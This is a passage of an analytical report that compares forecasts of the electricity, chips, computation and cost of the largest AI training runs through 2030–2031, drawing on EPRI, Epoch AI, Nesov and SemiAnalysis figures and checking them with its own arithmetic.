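At that rate, the power needed for the largest run would grow from about 80 MW at the start of 2025 to about 9 GW at the start of 2030 (own calculation).

### The three growth rates

The last column of the table varies one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input | Past growth a year | EPRI's assumption | Power at the start of 2030 (own arithmetic) |
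|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2-fold | 3.6- to 4.9-fold | 4–19 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% | 6–12 GW |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% | 7–11 GW |

The growth in computation matters most. The estimate of 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9, comes from an earlier Epoch AI study of the largest models since 2018. Grok 3 fits the trend, since it used about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4 had two years earlier, or 4.5-fold growth a year (own arithmetic). But the interval only measures how precisely Epoch AI knows the past trend, and EPRI acknowledges that it leaves out much of the uncertainty about whether the trend will continue.

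EPRI considers two developments that might slow this growth. The first is that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models with about a tenth of the computation of similar American ones. EPRI says better methods had already been cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, but companies had kept scaling up. The second is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They shift some computing from training to inference, but developers also have to train them, and more training makes them better.

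Cost is a more serious obstacle. The price of the largest training clusters has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from the $7 billion Memphis cluster, five more years of that growth would bring the price to about $560 billion (own arithmetic). EPRI expects fourfold growth in computation to end "almost certainly by the 2030s", but it cannot say when, so it extends the trend to 2030 as its best guess.

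EPRI averages two estimates of how fast hardware efficiency improves. Computation per watt rose 26% a year across about 50 chips released since 2010, and 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips. EPRI uses the average, 33%, as its lower value for yearly improvement. Its higher value, about 52%, also assumes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would double efficiency once over the five years.

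Nvidia's Blackwell generation supports the lower value. Its B200 chip delivers 62% more computation per watt than the H100, released two years earlier, which is a gain of 27% a year. With servers and networking included, the gain from the H100 to the GB200 is about 33% a year, based on Epoch AI's figures (own arithmetic). Over the past decade, however, better hardware and lower-precision number formats together raised efficiency 96-fold, or 58% a year. If that pace continued and the other inputs kept their middle values, the largest training run would need only about 5 GW in 2030 (own arithmetic).

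Run length is the only input for which EPRI expects a clear break from the past trend. Training runs for notable models have lengthened by 26% a year since 2010, and those for the largest models by about 50% a year since 2018. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days, and the longest disclosed run for a large recent model, Falcon-180B, took 180 days. EPRI assumes that run length will grow by only 10–20% a year, which would give runs of 160 to 250 days in 2030 (own arithmetic).

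### From growth rates to gigawatts

The most extreme combinations of these inputs give power growth of 2.0-fold and 3.3-fold a year (own arithmetic). The three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so EPRI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input and puts the three values into the formula. The median result is 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results lie between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold.

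A reader can reproduce that range by treating each input's range as a 90% interval of a log-normal distribution, the type EPRI uses. About four fifths of the spread then comes from the growth in computation (own arithmetic). The range is probably too narrow, because the simulation treats EPRI's two efficiency values as an uncertainty interval, although EPRI describes them as plausible scenarios, not as bounds. The simulation also gives almost no weight to a sharp slowdown in the growth of computation.

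The 4–16 GW estimate starts from about 80 MW at the start of 2025, a level derived in the appendix. The main text says that power grows from "around 100 MW in early 2025", but five years of growth from 100 MW would give 5–21 GW. To get the lower starting level, You and Owen fitted a trend line to the power used for the five largest models at each point in time, among those with enough data. They then raised the line by 0.84 standard deviations to represent the very largest runs.

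| Power at the start of 2025 | Start of 2030, at 2.2-fold a year | Start of 2030, at 2.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (EPRI's trend line) | 4 GW | 16 GW |
| 100 MW (rounded figure in the text) | 5 GW | 21 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | 8 GW | 31 GW |

These results are this report's own calculations. EPRI has a good reason not to start from Grok 3, since a record run tends to lie above the trend and a single model is weak evidence. But the record run of 2030 may also lie above the trend. If it exceeded the trend by as much as Grok 3 did, it would need 8–31 GW.

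The calculation also shows that "by 2030" means the start of that year. One more year of growth at the same rates would give 9–48 GW at the end of 2030 (own arithmetic), so forecasts for dates only a few months apart can differ by many gigawatts.

### The limit on run length

EPRI's reason for expecting runs to stop lengthening so fast comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts early, it can train for longer. If it waits, the same money buys faster chips. The total computation by the deadline is

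computation = speed the budget buys at the start × time left until the deadline

If computing speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g*, a training run does the most total computation when it lasts 1/*g* years. Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 0.281, so the best length would be about 3.6 years. A longer run would do less computation than a 3.6-year run that started later on better chips and finished on the same day.

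Training methods also improve, and a company may have to keep the methods it chose at the start of a run. Adding their rate of improvement, 0.541, brings the total rate to 0.822 and the limit to 1 ÷ 0.822, or 1.2 years, which is the 14–15 months that EPRI uses. Growing budgets would shorten the limit to 6.5 months if a company could not add chips during a run, because it would then do better to wait for more money. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case in which budgets grow, methods improve and companies can add chips during a run. The limit in that case is 10.2 months.

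The limit on run length depends heavily on how fast methods improve, and newer estimates have shortened it. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, assume that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. They find that training runs for the largest language models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, runs should reach the limit around May 2027, although any date between August 2025 and September 2029 is plausible.

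This later estimate supports EPRI's average growth rate for run length but not its smooth curve. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year until May 2027 and then stopped growing, it would increase by an average of 17% a year between 2025 and 2030, within EPRI's 10–20%. With EPRI's middle values for the other inputs, power would grow 2.1-fold a year until May 2027 and 2.9-fold a year afterwards. The largest run would need about 0.9 GW at the start of 2028 and 8 GW at the start of 2030 (all own arithmetic). So if the largest run's power were slightly below EPRI's range in early 2028, that would be a poor reason to reject its forecast for 2030.

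### Why the historical baseline is lower

That result depends on companies building clusters faster to make up for shorter runs. They could instead accept slower growth in computation, as EPRI's warning about its formula implies.

You and Owen therefore give a second forecast, which ignores the three factors and extends the past growth in power. The power needed for the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018, and continuing at that rate gives 4 GW in 2030. That growth rate is also the low end of the simulation. If clusters kept their old pace while growth in run length fell from 26% to 15% a year, computation would grow about 3.8-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. If run-length growth fell from 50% to 15%, computation would grow only 3.2-fold (own arithmetic).

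The choice between about 4 GW and about 9 GW therefore depends on which trend companies try to maintain. EPRI argues that it will be the trend in computation, which has grown steadily while much else in the industry changed. It adds that a larger run needs more data and more preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare. This is a good reason to think that computation won't grow much faster than fourfold a year, but a weaker reason to think that companies would speed up construction to keep it growing that fast, since larger clusters cost far more than longer runs.

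### The 2024 study of what is feasible

Epoch AI had made a similar calculation a year earlier, in August 2024. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, the size that fourfold yearly growth would reach, would be feasible by the end of the decade. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit numbers by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power used for Llama, or 6 GW.

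The study then estimated the largest run that each possible bottleneck would allow.

| Bottleneck | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several sites (2–45 GW) | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays within the training process | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

The last bottleneck exists because a model must process batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time however many chips a company has. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP was likely possible and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. It did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for such a run.

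For a training run spread across several sites, its best estimate was 8 GW. It projected that total US data-centre capacity would reach 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW needed for other uses and 30 GW left for AI. The leading company might control a third of that 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one run.

Later evidence suggests that the study assumed too little growth in AI capacity and too large a share of a company's chips for its largest run. SemiAnalysis expects AI capacity in the United States to reach 56 GW by 2028. The study's 80% share looks very high next to OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the leading company had a third of the 56 GW and gave 15% of its chips to its largest run, it could support a run of only 2.8 GW (own arithmetic). To train at 8 GW, the company would have to set aside much of its other work during the run.

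The estimate for one site also assumes a long training run. A 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days of training to reach 2×10^29 FLOP, longer than the 8.6 months (about 260 days) that Emberson and Edelman later considered worthwhile.

### The check from AI supercomputers

EPRI compares its forecast with the growth of the largest AI supercomputers, meaning systems of AI chips on one campus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 paper co-written by Epoch AI staff, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers. In the leading systems, the number of chips had grown 1.6-fold a year, the cost of hardware 1.9-fold and power about twofold.

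The study extended these trends from Colossus, which by March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 MW of power. The 9 GW system it projects for June 2030 would have 2 million chips and cost $200 billion in hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building. According to the study, the chips and the money are attainable, and power is the main obstacle.

The supercomputer estimate of 9 GW almost exactly matches the middle of EPRI's forecast only because its higher starting point offsets its slower growth. It starts from 300 MW and grows about 1.9-fold a year, while EPRI's forecast starts from 80 MW and grows 2.6-fold. If EPRI's 80 MW grew at the supercomputers' rate, the largest run would need only about 2 GW at the start of 2030 (own arithmetic).

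The supercomputer study also measures clusters, and a training run may use only part of one. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the computing speed needed for the largest known runs. At that ratio, the largest run on a 9 GW system would draw about 0.9 GW. A tenth is probably too low for the most ambitious developers, since Grok 3 used about half as many chips as Colossus had a month after the model's release. A run using half of the 2030 system would draw about 4.5 GW (own arithmetic), close to EPRI's historical baseline.

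The data also cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and some of the early leaders were government machines used mainly for scientific research. The computing speed of company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for all leading systems, so the forecast for 2030 might have been somewhat higher if the study had used only company-owned systems.

### One run at several sites

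If no single site can supply 9 GW, a company could divide the run among several. Google has already done this with its Gemini models, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example. EPRI reports that Google has connected training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* expected four Google campuses, one of them about 50 miles from the others, to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026.

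In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch. Chips may sit idle while the sites exchange results.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, works through a 10 GW run of this kind. Its hypothetical network uses 4,800 km of optical fibre to connect 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas-fired power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The sites would hold 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the total used to train Grok 4.

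Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process. The sites would have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, so distance is a minor problem. The sites would mainly need network capacity, because the model in the example has 72 trillion parameters. A connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, would complete the exchange in about 220 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

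The 5×10^28 FLOP is a quarter of what the 2024 study estimated for a 5 GW campus. The later study assumes a run about a third as long, on chips that companies could already buy, whereas the 2024 study assumed the more efficient chips of 2030.

The example strongly suggests that distance would not prevent a 10 GW run, though it is only a design. The largest comparable test Epoch AI cites is Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Companies still prefer large campuses, which are simpler to operate and leave them free to adopt training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI expects them to seek as much power as possible at each site and to connect distant sites when they have no better option, particularly for runs above 10 GW.

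Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that by December 2025, Microsoft, Google and other large companies were building interconnected data centres of around a gigawatt each. Ten of these could share a 10 GW training run, but they would still need 10 GW of power in total, and the company training the model would still have to buy all the chips.

### Power supply and later estimates

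EPRI does not model whether power companies and developers can supply the electricity. It says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites, and considers growth at the upper end of its range less likely to be achievable. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the white paper that announced plans for data centres of several gigawatts are consistent with the lower end. The plans EPRI lists would bring individual data centres to 2–5 GW by 2030.

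EPRI's forecast for the whole industry gives another reason to doubt the upper end. EPRI estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 10 GW of capacity in 2025 and will have more than 100 GW in 2030. It reaches the 2030 figure mainly by extrapolating growth in chip supply and in investment by the largest cloud companies. The largest run would grow from about 1% of world capacity to between 4% and 16% (own arithmetic). EPRI also cites a forecast that training all models in 2030 will take about five times as much computation as the largest run. If power followed the same ratio, a 16 GW run would imply about 80 GW for training, leaving little of a 100 GW total for experiments and for serving customers. A 4 GW run would imply only about 20 GW for training.

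EPRI's later report, *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), projects that US data centres of all kinds will use 9–17% of the country's electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. More data centres would allow a larger training run, but they would also compete with it for power. EPRI forecasts that US AI data centres will need 50 GW in 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) calculates that if this tenfold growth continued for another five years, they would need 500 GW in 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today.

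In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computation for the leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with the white paper's 4.2-fold. At that rate, with EPRI's other middle values, the largest run would need about 21 GW at the start of 2030 (own arithmetic), above the top of EPRI's range. The two growth rates cover different models and periods, so the newer one does not simply replace the older. Growth at individual sites fits the white paper better. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year (own arithmetic) and near the low end of EPRI's range.

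Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using the finished model. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a very large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. Investors also want returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. On past trends, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

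The argument applies most directly to a company's whole fleet of chips. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of those chips, but that share cannot rise indefinitely. If growth in computation fell from 4.2-fold to threefold a year in 2028 and 2029, the middle forecast for the start of 2030 would drop from about 9 GW to 4.5 GW (own arithmetic).

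## A 2026 forecast from chip roadmaps and laboratory capacity

Vladimir Nesov's 2026 forecast covers the largest models of each year from 2023 to 2031. It estimates that pretraining takes about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, 2×10^28 for a 2028 model and 2.2×10^29 for a 2031 model. EPRI extended past growth rates, whereas Nesov estimates how much power a leading company will have, which chips will use it and how much of that power one run will get.

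### From gigawatts to FLOP

Nesov assumes every pretraining run lasts three months and achieves 40% utilisation. He counts 16-bit operations for the 2023 model because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. He counts 8-bit operations for later models. Each model trains on the capacity the company had at the end of the previous year.

| Model | Company's capacity a year earlier | Power for pretraining | Share (own arithmetic) | Chips | FLOP |
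|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 20 MW | – | A100 | 2.1×10^25 |
| 2024 | – | 50 MW | – | H100 | 2×10^26 |
| 2025 | – | 150 MW | – | H100 | 6×10^26 |
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 300 MW | 15–30% | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3×10^27 |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 25–33% | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6×10^27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 30% | Blackwell | 2×10^28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 29% | Rubin | 8×10^28 |
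| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 25% | Rubin | 10^29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 28% | Feynman | 2.2×10^29 |

The power figures are critical IT power. To get from power to chips, Nesov counts compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A Blackwell chip has two. He estimates that a gigawatt can run 730,000 to 930,000 Blackwell dies, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 800,000, falls in the middle. For the 2028 model this gives (own arithmetic):

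3 × 800,000 dies × 2.5×10^15 operations a second × 40% × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.9×10^28 FLOP

With 16-bit numbers the same run would total about 10^28, half of what Dean's forecast reaches by early 2027.

Companies usually train models on chips that are a generation old. Nesov expects them to need the newest racks, which have the most memory, to serve their largest models to customers. Those racks become free for training when the next generation arrives.

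Nvidia plans Feynman as the generation after Rubin, so Nesov has to guess its performance. He assumes that each die will draw 30% more power than Rubin's and work 60% faster. An error in these figures would change the forecast little, since 11 GW of Rubin chips would still reach about 1.8×10^29 FLOP. His fixed training time of three months matters more, because a run of 8.6 months, the limit that Emberson and Edelman calculated, would bring the 2031 model to about 6×10^29 FLOP. Both totals are this report's own calculations.

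### What one laboratory controls

Nesov's capacity figures rest largely on *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Patel gave two very different figures for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2026. Early in the interview he said 5 or 6 GW, with OpenAI slightly higher. About an hour later he said Anthropic would reach "two-plus gigawatts this year" and that both companies would have 10 GW by the end of 2027.

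The higher figure explicitly includes servers on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Nesov thinks the lower figure covers only capacity that Anthropic rents directly. The difference matters for training because a developer may be unable to reassign the cloud companies' servers to research, as Epoch AI notes. Nesov uses the lower figure, past growth and known chip orders to estimate that Anthropic will have 3 GW at the end of 2026. He assumes 3–4 GW for a leading company and thinks OpenAI may have more.

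His reading is reasonable, but it requires cloud providers to run about half of Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that they ran only about 10% of it in 2025, and an earlier, rougher estimate implied 20%. At those shares, a total of 5–6 GW would leave Anthropic running 4 to 5.4 GW itself (own arithmetic). Patel described such arrangements as one way for Anthropic to get computing at short notice, so the cloud providers' share may have risen since. He may also have misspoken. Earlier in the interview he said that both companies already had 2 to 2.5 GW, which would leave Anthropic almost no growth for the rest of the year.

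The 5–6 GW figure is partly an estimate of how much computing Anthropic would need. Patel assumed that Anthropic's annual revenue would keep rising by $6 billion a month for ten months. Serving the extra $60 billion of business would take about $40 billion of computing a year, or 4 GW at $10 billion per gigawatt, even if research did not grow. He thought Anthropic would find it very hard to get that much, because it had signed fewer contracts in advance than OpenAI.

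Nesov's starting point of 1–2 GW is better supported. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic at about 1.4 GW, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Both companies fall within Nesov's range, though the Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI described its rival to investors.

### How much of it one run gets

Nesov assumes that a single pretraining run uses between a quarter and a third of the company's capacity in most years. He offers no direct evidence for that share, and a later interview with Patel suggests it is too high.

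In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel said in August 2026 that the leading laboratories had been using about 50% of their computing for research (testing ideas), 10% for development (the training runs themselves) and 40% for inference. He said pretraining Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 MW for about two months, when the company had gigawatts of capacity.

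Nesov thinks Mythos 5 was probably trained with about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, his figure for 2026. If Patel was describing the same model, it used less than half the energy Nesov assumes. On the same chips, that would give under 6×10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic), though more efficient chips could make the difference smaller.

If companies kept giving their largest run only a tenth of their capacity, the 2028 model would get 1 GW and 6×10^27 FLOP, and the 2031 model would get 4 GW and 8×10^28 FLOP (own arithmetic). Patel attributes the small share to the difficulty of coordinating clusters and putting enough chips in one place. Nesov doesn't account for that difficulty, assigning 3 or 5 GW to a run without specifying how many sites would supply it. But Patel also expects training's share to rise as AI takes over more of the research, so a tenth may be too low for 2031.

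### Why growth slows after 2028

Pretraining grows 15-fold in the two years from the 2026 model to the 2028 model, or about 3.9-fold a year, and then 11-fold over the next three years, or about 2.2-fold a year. The table shows the two causes of growth separately.

| Growth (own arithmetic) | 2026 to 2028 | 2028 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the run | 10-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Computation per watt | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
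| Total | 15-fold | 11-fold |

The slowdown comes entirely from slower growth in power. If power kept growing tenfold every two years, the 2031 model would need about 95 GW (own arithmetic). That is close to the power of Aschenbrenner's cluster and more than twice the capacity Nesov expects the entire company to have.

Hardware efficiency improves faster than before, mainly because Nvidia designed Rubin for 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas earlier chips were twice as fast. With 16-bit numbers, a gigawatt of Rubin chips would outperform a gigawatt of Blackwell chips by only about 15% (own calculation). Nesov's later figures therefore depend on 8-bit training working well for the largest models.

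Nesov expects power to grow more slowly because of limited chip supply. Until 2027 a leading company can triple its capacity each year by taking a larger share of the world's chips. From 2028 he ties the company's growth to SemiAnalysis's estimate of world AI capacity, which slows that growth to between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI makes the same argument with an example. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the industry, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production.

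In 2025, Nesov expected growth to slow for financial reasons. He calculated that a training system on the existing trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and thought nobody would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become far more useful. Otherwise, growth would drop to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which computing gets cheaper. In the more optimistic 2026 forecast, the company's capacity is still growing by 12 GW in 2030.

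The slowdown may also come later than Nesov expects. In August Patel forecast that the world would add 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, 70 GW in 2028 and 90–100 GW in 2029. The company in Nesov's forecast adds 7 GW in 2028, a tenth of Patel's figure for the world. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to take 40–50% of the additions in 2027 and a rising share after that. If the two equally split 40–50% of the new capacity in 2027 and half of it in 2028, each would have 15–18 GW at the end of 2027 and 33–35 GW a year later, about twice Nesov's 17 GW (own arithmetic). Servers that cloud providers run explain only part of the difference.

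Patel does not think this growth is certain. If each company kept tripling its capacity, the two would reach a combined 100 GW by the end of 2028, which he calls a very aggressive goal. They would have to outbid everyone else for capacity, paying perhaps $25–50 million a year per megawatt instead of the usual $10–15 million. They might not earn enough to pay this if safety concerns or regulation kept them from releasing their best models.

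### Larger models, too little data

Nesov mainly forecasts how large models will be. A model has to be small enough to answer customers at a reasonable speed. For each token it produces (a word or part of a word), the chips must read parameters from memory, and a model too large for one rack has to pass each token through several racks in turn. Nesov sets a minimum speed of 80 tokens a second, which allows a model to span two racks of Nvidia's GB200. Half of their combined memory of nearly 28 terabytes can hold parameters, enough for about 27 trillion at half a byte each.

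Memory severely limited model size in 2024. The best size for the available training computation was 4.2 trillion parameters, but servers could handle little more than 1 trillion. Nesov expects servers to have room for 442 trillion parameters by 2028, more than companies will have the computation to train.

They will also run short of data. Large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but increases the amount of data they need. Nesov starts from Meta's finding that a model using all its parameters learns best from about 40 tokens per parameter. He triples this ratio for models that use one parameter in eight and multiplies the ratio by six for those that use one in thirty. He assumes that companies have 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text.

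| | 2026 model | 2028 model | 2031 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal amount of data, in tokens | 160 trillion | 900 trillion | 3,000 trillion |
| Passes through the available data | under 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Parameters used per token | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The 2028 model needs 4.5 times as much data as it has. Nesov assumes the company makes up for the shortfall in equal parts, by training a model 2.1 times larger than the ideal and going through the data 2.1 times. The number of FLOP stays the same, because computation depends on parameters multiplied by tokens processed. The shortage therefore does not cause the slowdown in his FLOP figures, but it makes each FLOP less useful. He estimates that the 2028 model will benefit from the equivalent of 20 times the 2026 model's computation, whereas better design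 and enough data would have given 30 times. From 2028 to 2031 he expects an improvement about two thirds as large.

The 200 trillion figure is an assumption. One reader objected that companies may have much more data, including images, video and code from their users. If they don't, they might decide that a fourth pass through the same data is a poor use of 11 GW and make the run smaller.

They could spend the computation on reinforcement learning instead, which Nesov's totals exclude. Dean expected pretraining to make up 40% of the training budget in 2026 and much less after that. Even if pretraining's share stayed at 40%, total training for the 2031 model would be about 5.5×10^29 FLOP (own arithmetic). This would not necessarily require a larger cluster, because reinforcement learning can follow pretraining on the same chips. Patel said that reinforcement learning for Mythos used less power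 at any one site than pretraining did.

Nesov works alone from public information and gives no probabilities or ranges for his FLOP figures. His estimates for 2026 and 2027 concern chips that companies have bought or ordered, but those for 2029 onwards depend on chips that are not yet in use and on an assumed share of an inferred capacity. The later estimates are therefore better read as one consistent scenario than as a median forecast.

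### Europe 2031's regional totals

Europe 2031 forecasts the world's capacity rather than one company's. It starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, which gives the 370 GW for 2031 mentioned earlier. It then divides the total by region.

| Region | Share in 2031 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 255 GW (own arithmetic) |
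| China | 15% | about 56 GW (own arithmetic) |
| Europe | just over 5% | almost 21 GW |
| Rest of the world | 11% | about 41 GW (own arithmetic) |

The European figure comes from a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW, and assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. The American share is what remains after subtracting the other three. Measuring capacity by power also overstates China's position, because Chinese chips are less efficient. China currently has about 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only 5% in H100-equivalents.

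In Nesov's forecast, the leading company would have 40 GW at the end of 2030, about 11% of Europe 2031's world total, and its 11 GW training run would use 3% of that total (own arithmetic). Adding Patel's yearly additions, and another 100 GW in 2030, to the 30 GW at the start of 2026 gives a similar world total of 370–380 GW (own arithmetic). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Europe 2031 used an estimate by Patel to check how many chips the world's lithography machines could make.

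## The forecasts in common units

Comparing the largest training runs requires their power, chips, FLOP and cost, but most forecasters published only some of these figures. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives chips, power and cost, but no FLOP. Dean gives FLOP and the shares needed to calculate the number of chips. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives power and FLOP. EPRI forecasts power and adds that a training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Anthropic gives only power.

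In the table, "s" marks a figure stated in the source, "c" a conversion of the source's own figures, and "e" an extension to a year for which the source gives no figure. The conversions and extensions are this report's own arithmetic. A dash means that a conversion would be guesswork.

| Forecast | Year | Power of one run | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
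| Situational Awareness | 2027 | 3 GW (e) | 3 million (e) | 10^28 (e) | – |
| | 2028 | 10 GW (s) | 10 million (s) | 3×10^28 (c) | hundreds of billions (s) |
| | 2030 | 100 GW (s) | 100 million (s) | 3×10^29 (c) | over $1 trillion (s) |
| Dean | 2027 | 1.3–1.6 GW (c) | 1.9–2.9 million (c) | 2×10^28 (s) to 4×10^28 (c) | $40 billion (c) |
| | 2028 | 3.4 GW (e) | 8 million (e) | 2–8×10^28 (e) | $100 billion (e) |
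| | 2030 | 7 GW (e) | 25 million (e) | 0.8–2.4×10^29 (e) | $200 billion (e) |
| Anthropic | 2027 | 2 GW (s) | – | – | $60 billion (c) |
| | 2028 | 5 GW (s) | – | – | $150 billion (c) |
| | 2030 | 31 GW (e) | – | – | $900 billion (e) |
| EPRI | 2027 | 0.4–0.7 GW (e) | – | 7×10^27 (e) | $12–20 billion (e) |
| | 2028 | 1–2 GW (s) | – | 3×10^28 (e) | $30–60 billion (c) |
| | 2030 | 4–16 GW (s) | – | 5×10^29 (e) | hundreds of billions (s) |
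| Nesov | 2027 | 1 GW (s) | 1 million (c) | 6×10^27 (s) | $40 billion (c) |
| | 2028 | 3 GW (s) | 3 million (c) | 2×10^28 (s) | $110 billion (c) |
| | 2030 | 7 GW (s) | 8 million (c) | 10^29 (s) | $270 billion (c) |

SemiAnalysis has no row because it forecasts the whole industry's capacity. Estimating the size of one run from that would mean guessing both the leading company's share of the chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. Situational Awareness describes a cluster and Anthropic describes a data centre, so their rows assume that one run uses the whole site. Nesov's power figures exclude cooling, which would add 20–40%.

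### From chips to FLOP and from gigawatts to dollars

The FLOP for Situational Awareness assume a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, the middle of EPRI's typical range:

100 million × 10^15 operations a second × 35% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3×10^29 FLOP

In its 2024 study of what would be feasible by 2030, Epoch AI also estimated 100 million H100-equivalents for training, but it expected them to support a run of 9×10^29 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers, those chips would reach that total in about 150 days (own arithmetic). A threefold difference in FLOP can therefore come entirely from the number format and run length.

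Most of the converted costs use Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power or, for Nesov, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. For Dean's 2027 runs, the table uses his own prices of $15,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent.

Applying one price until 2030 assumes that a gigawatt of hardware will not get much cheaper. EPRI defends a similar assumption by noting that computation per watt and computation per dollar improve at similar rates, about 40% and 30% a year, so the power drawn per dollar of chips hardly changes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. If computation per watt kept improving by 40%, the price of a gigawatt would fall by about 6% a year, to $23 billion in 2030 (own arithmetic). The converted costs for that year could then be nearly 30% too high, but that error is small compared with the differences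 between the rows.

### Extending EPRI's computation

EPRI forecasts growth in computation but does not say how many FLOP the largest run will use in 2030. Five years of growth from Grok 3, which finished its main training in January 2025, gives:

4×10^26 × 4.2^5 ≈ 5×10^29 FLOP

Growth of 3.6-fold a year, the low end of EPRI's interval, gives 2×10^29 FLOP, and growth of 4.9-fold, the high end, gives 1.1×10^30. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, supports the middle value, since it forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the computation of the leading models at the time of publication. Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, is the largest run whose size Epoch AI knows. Starting the projection from Grok 4 in mid-2025 gives a slightly lower total of 3×10^29 (own arithmetic).

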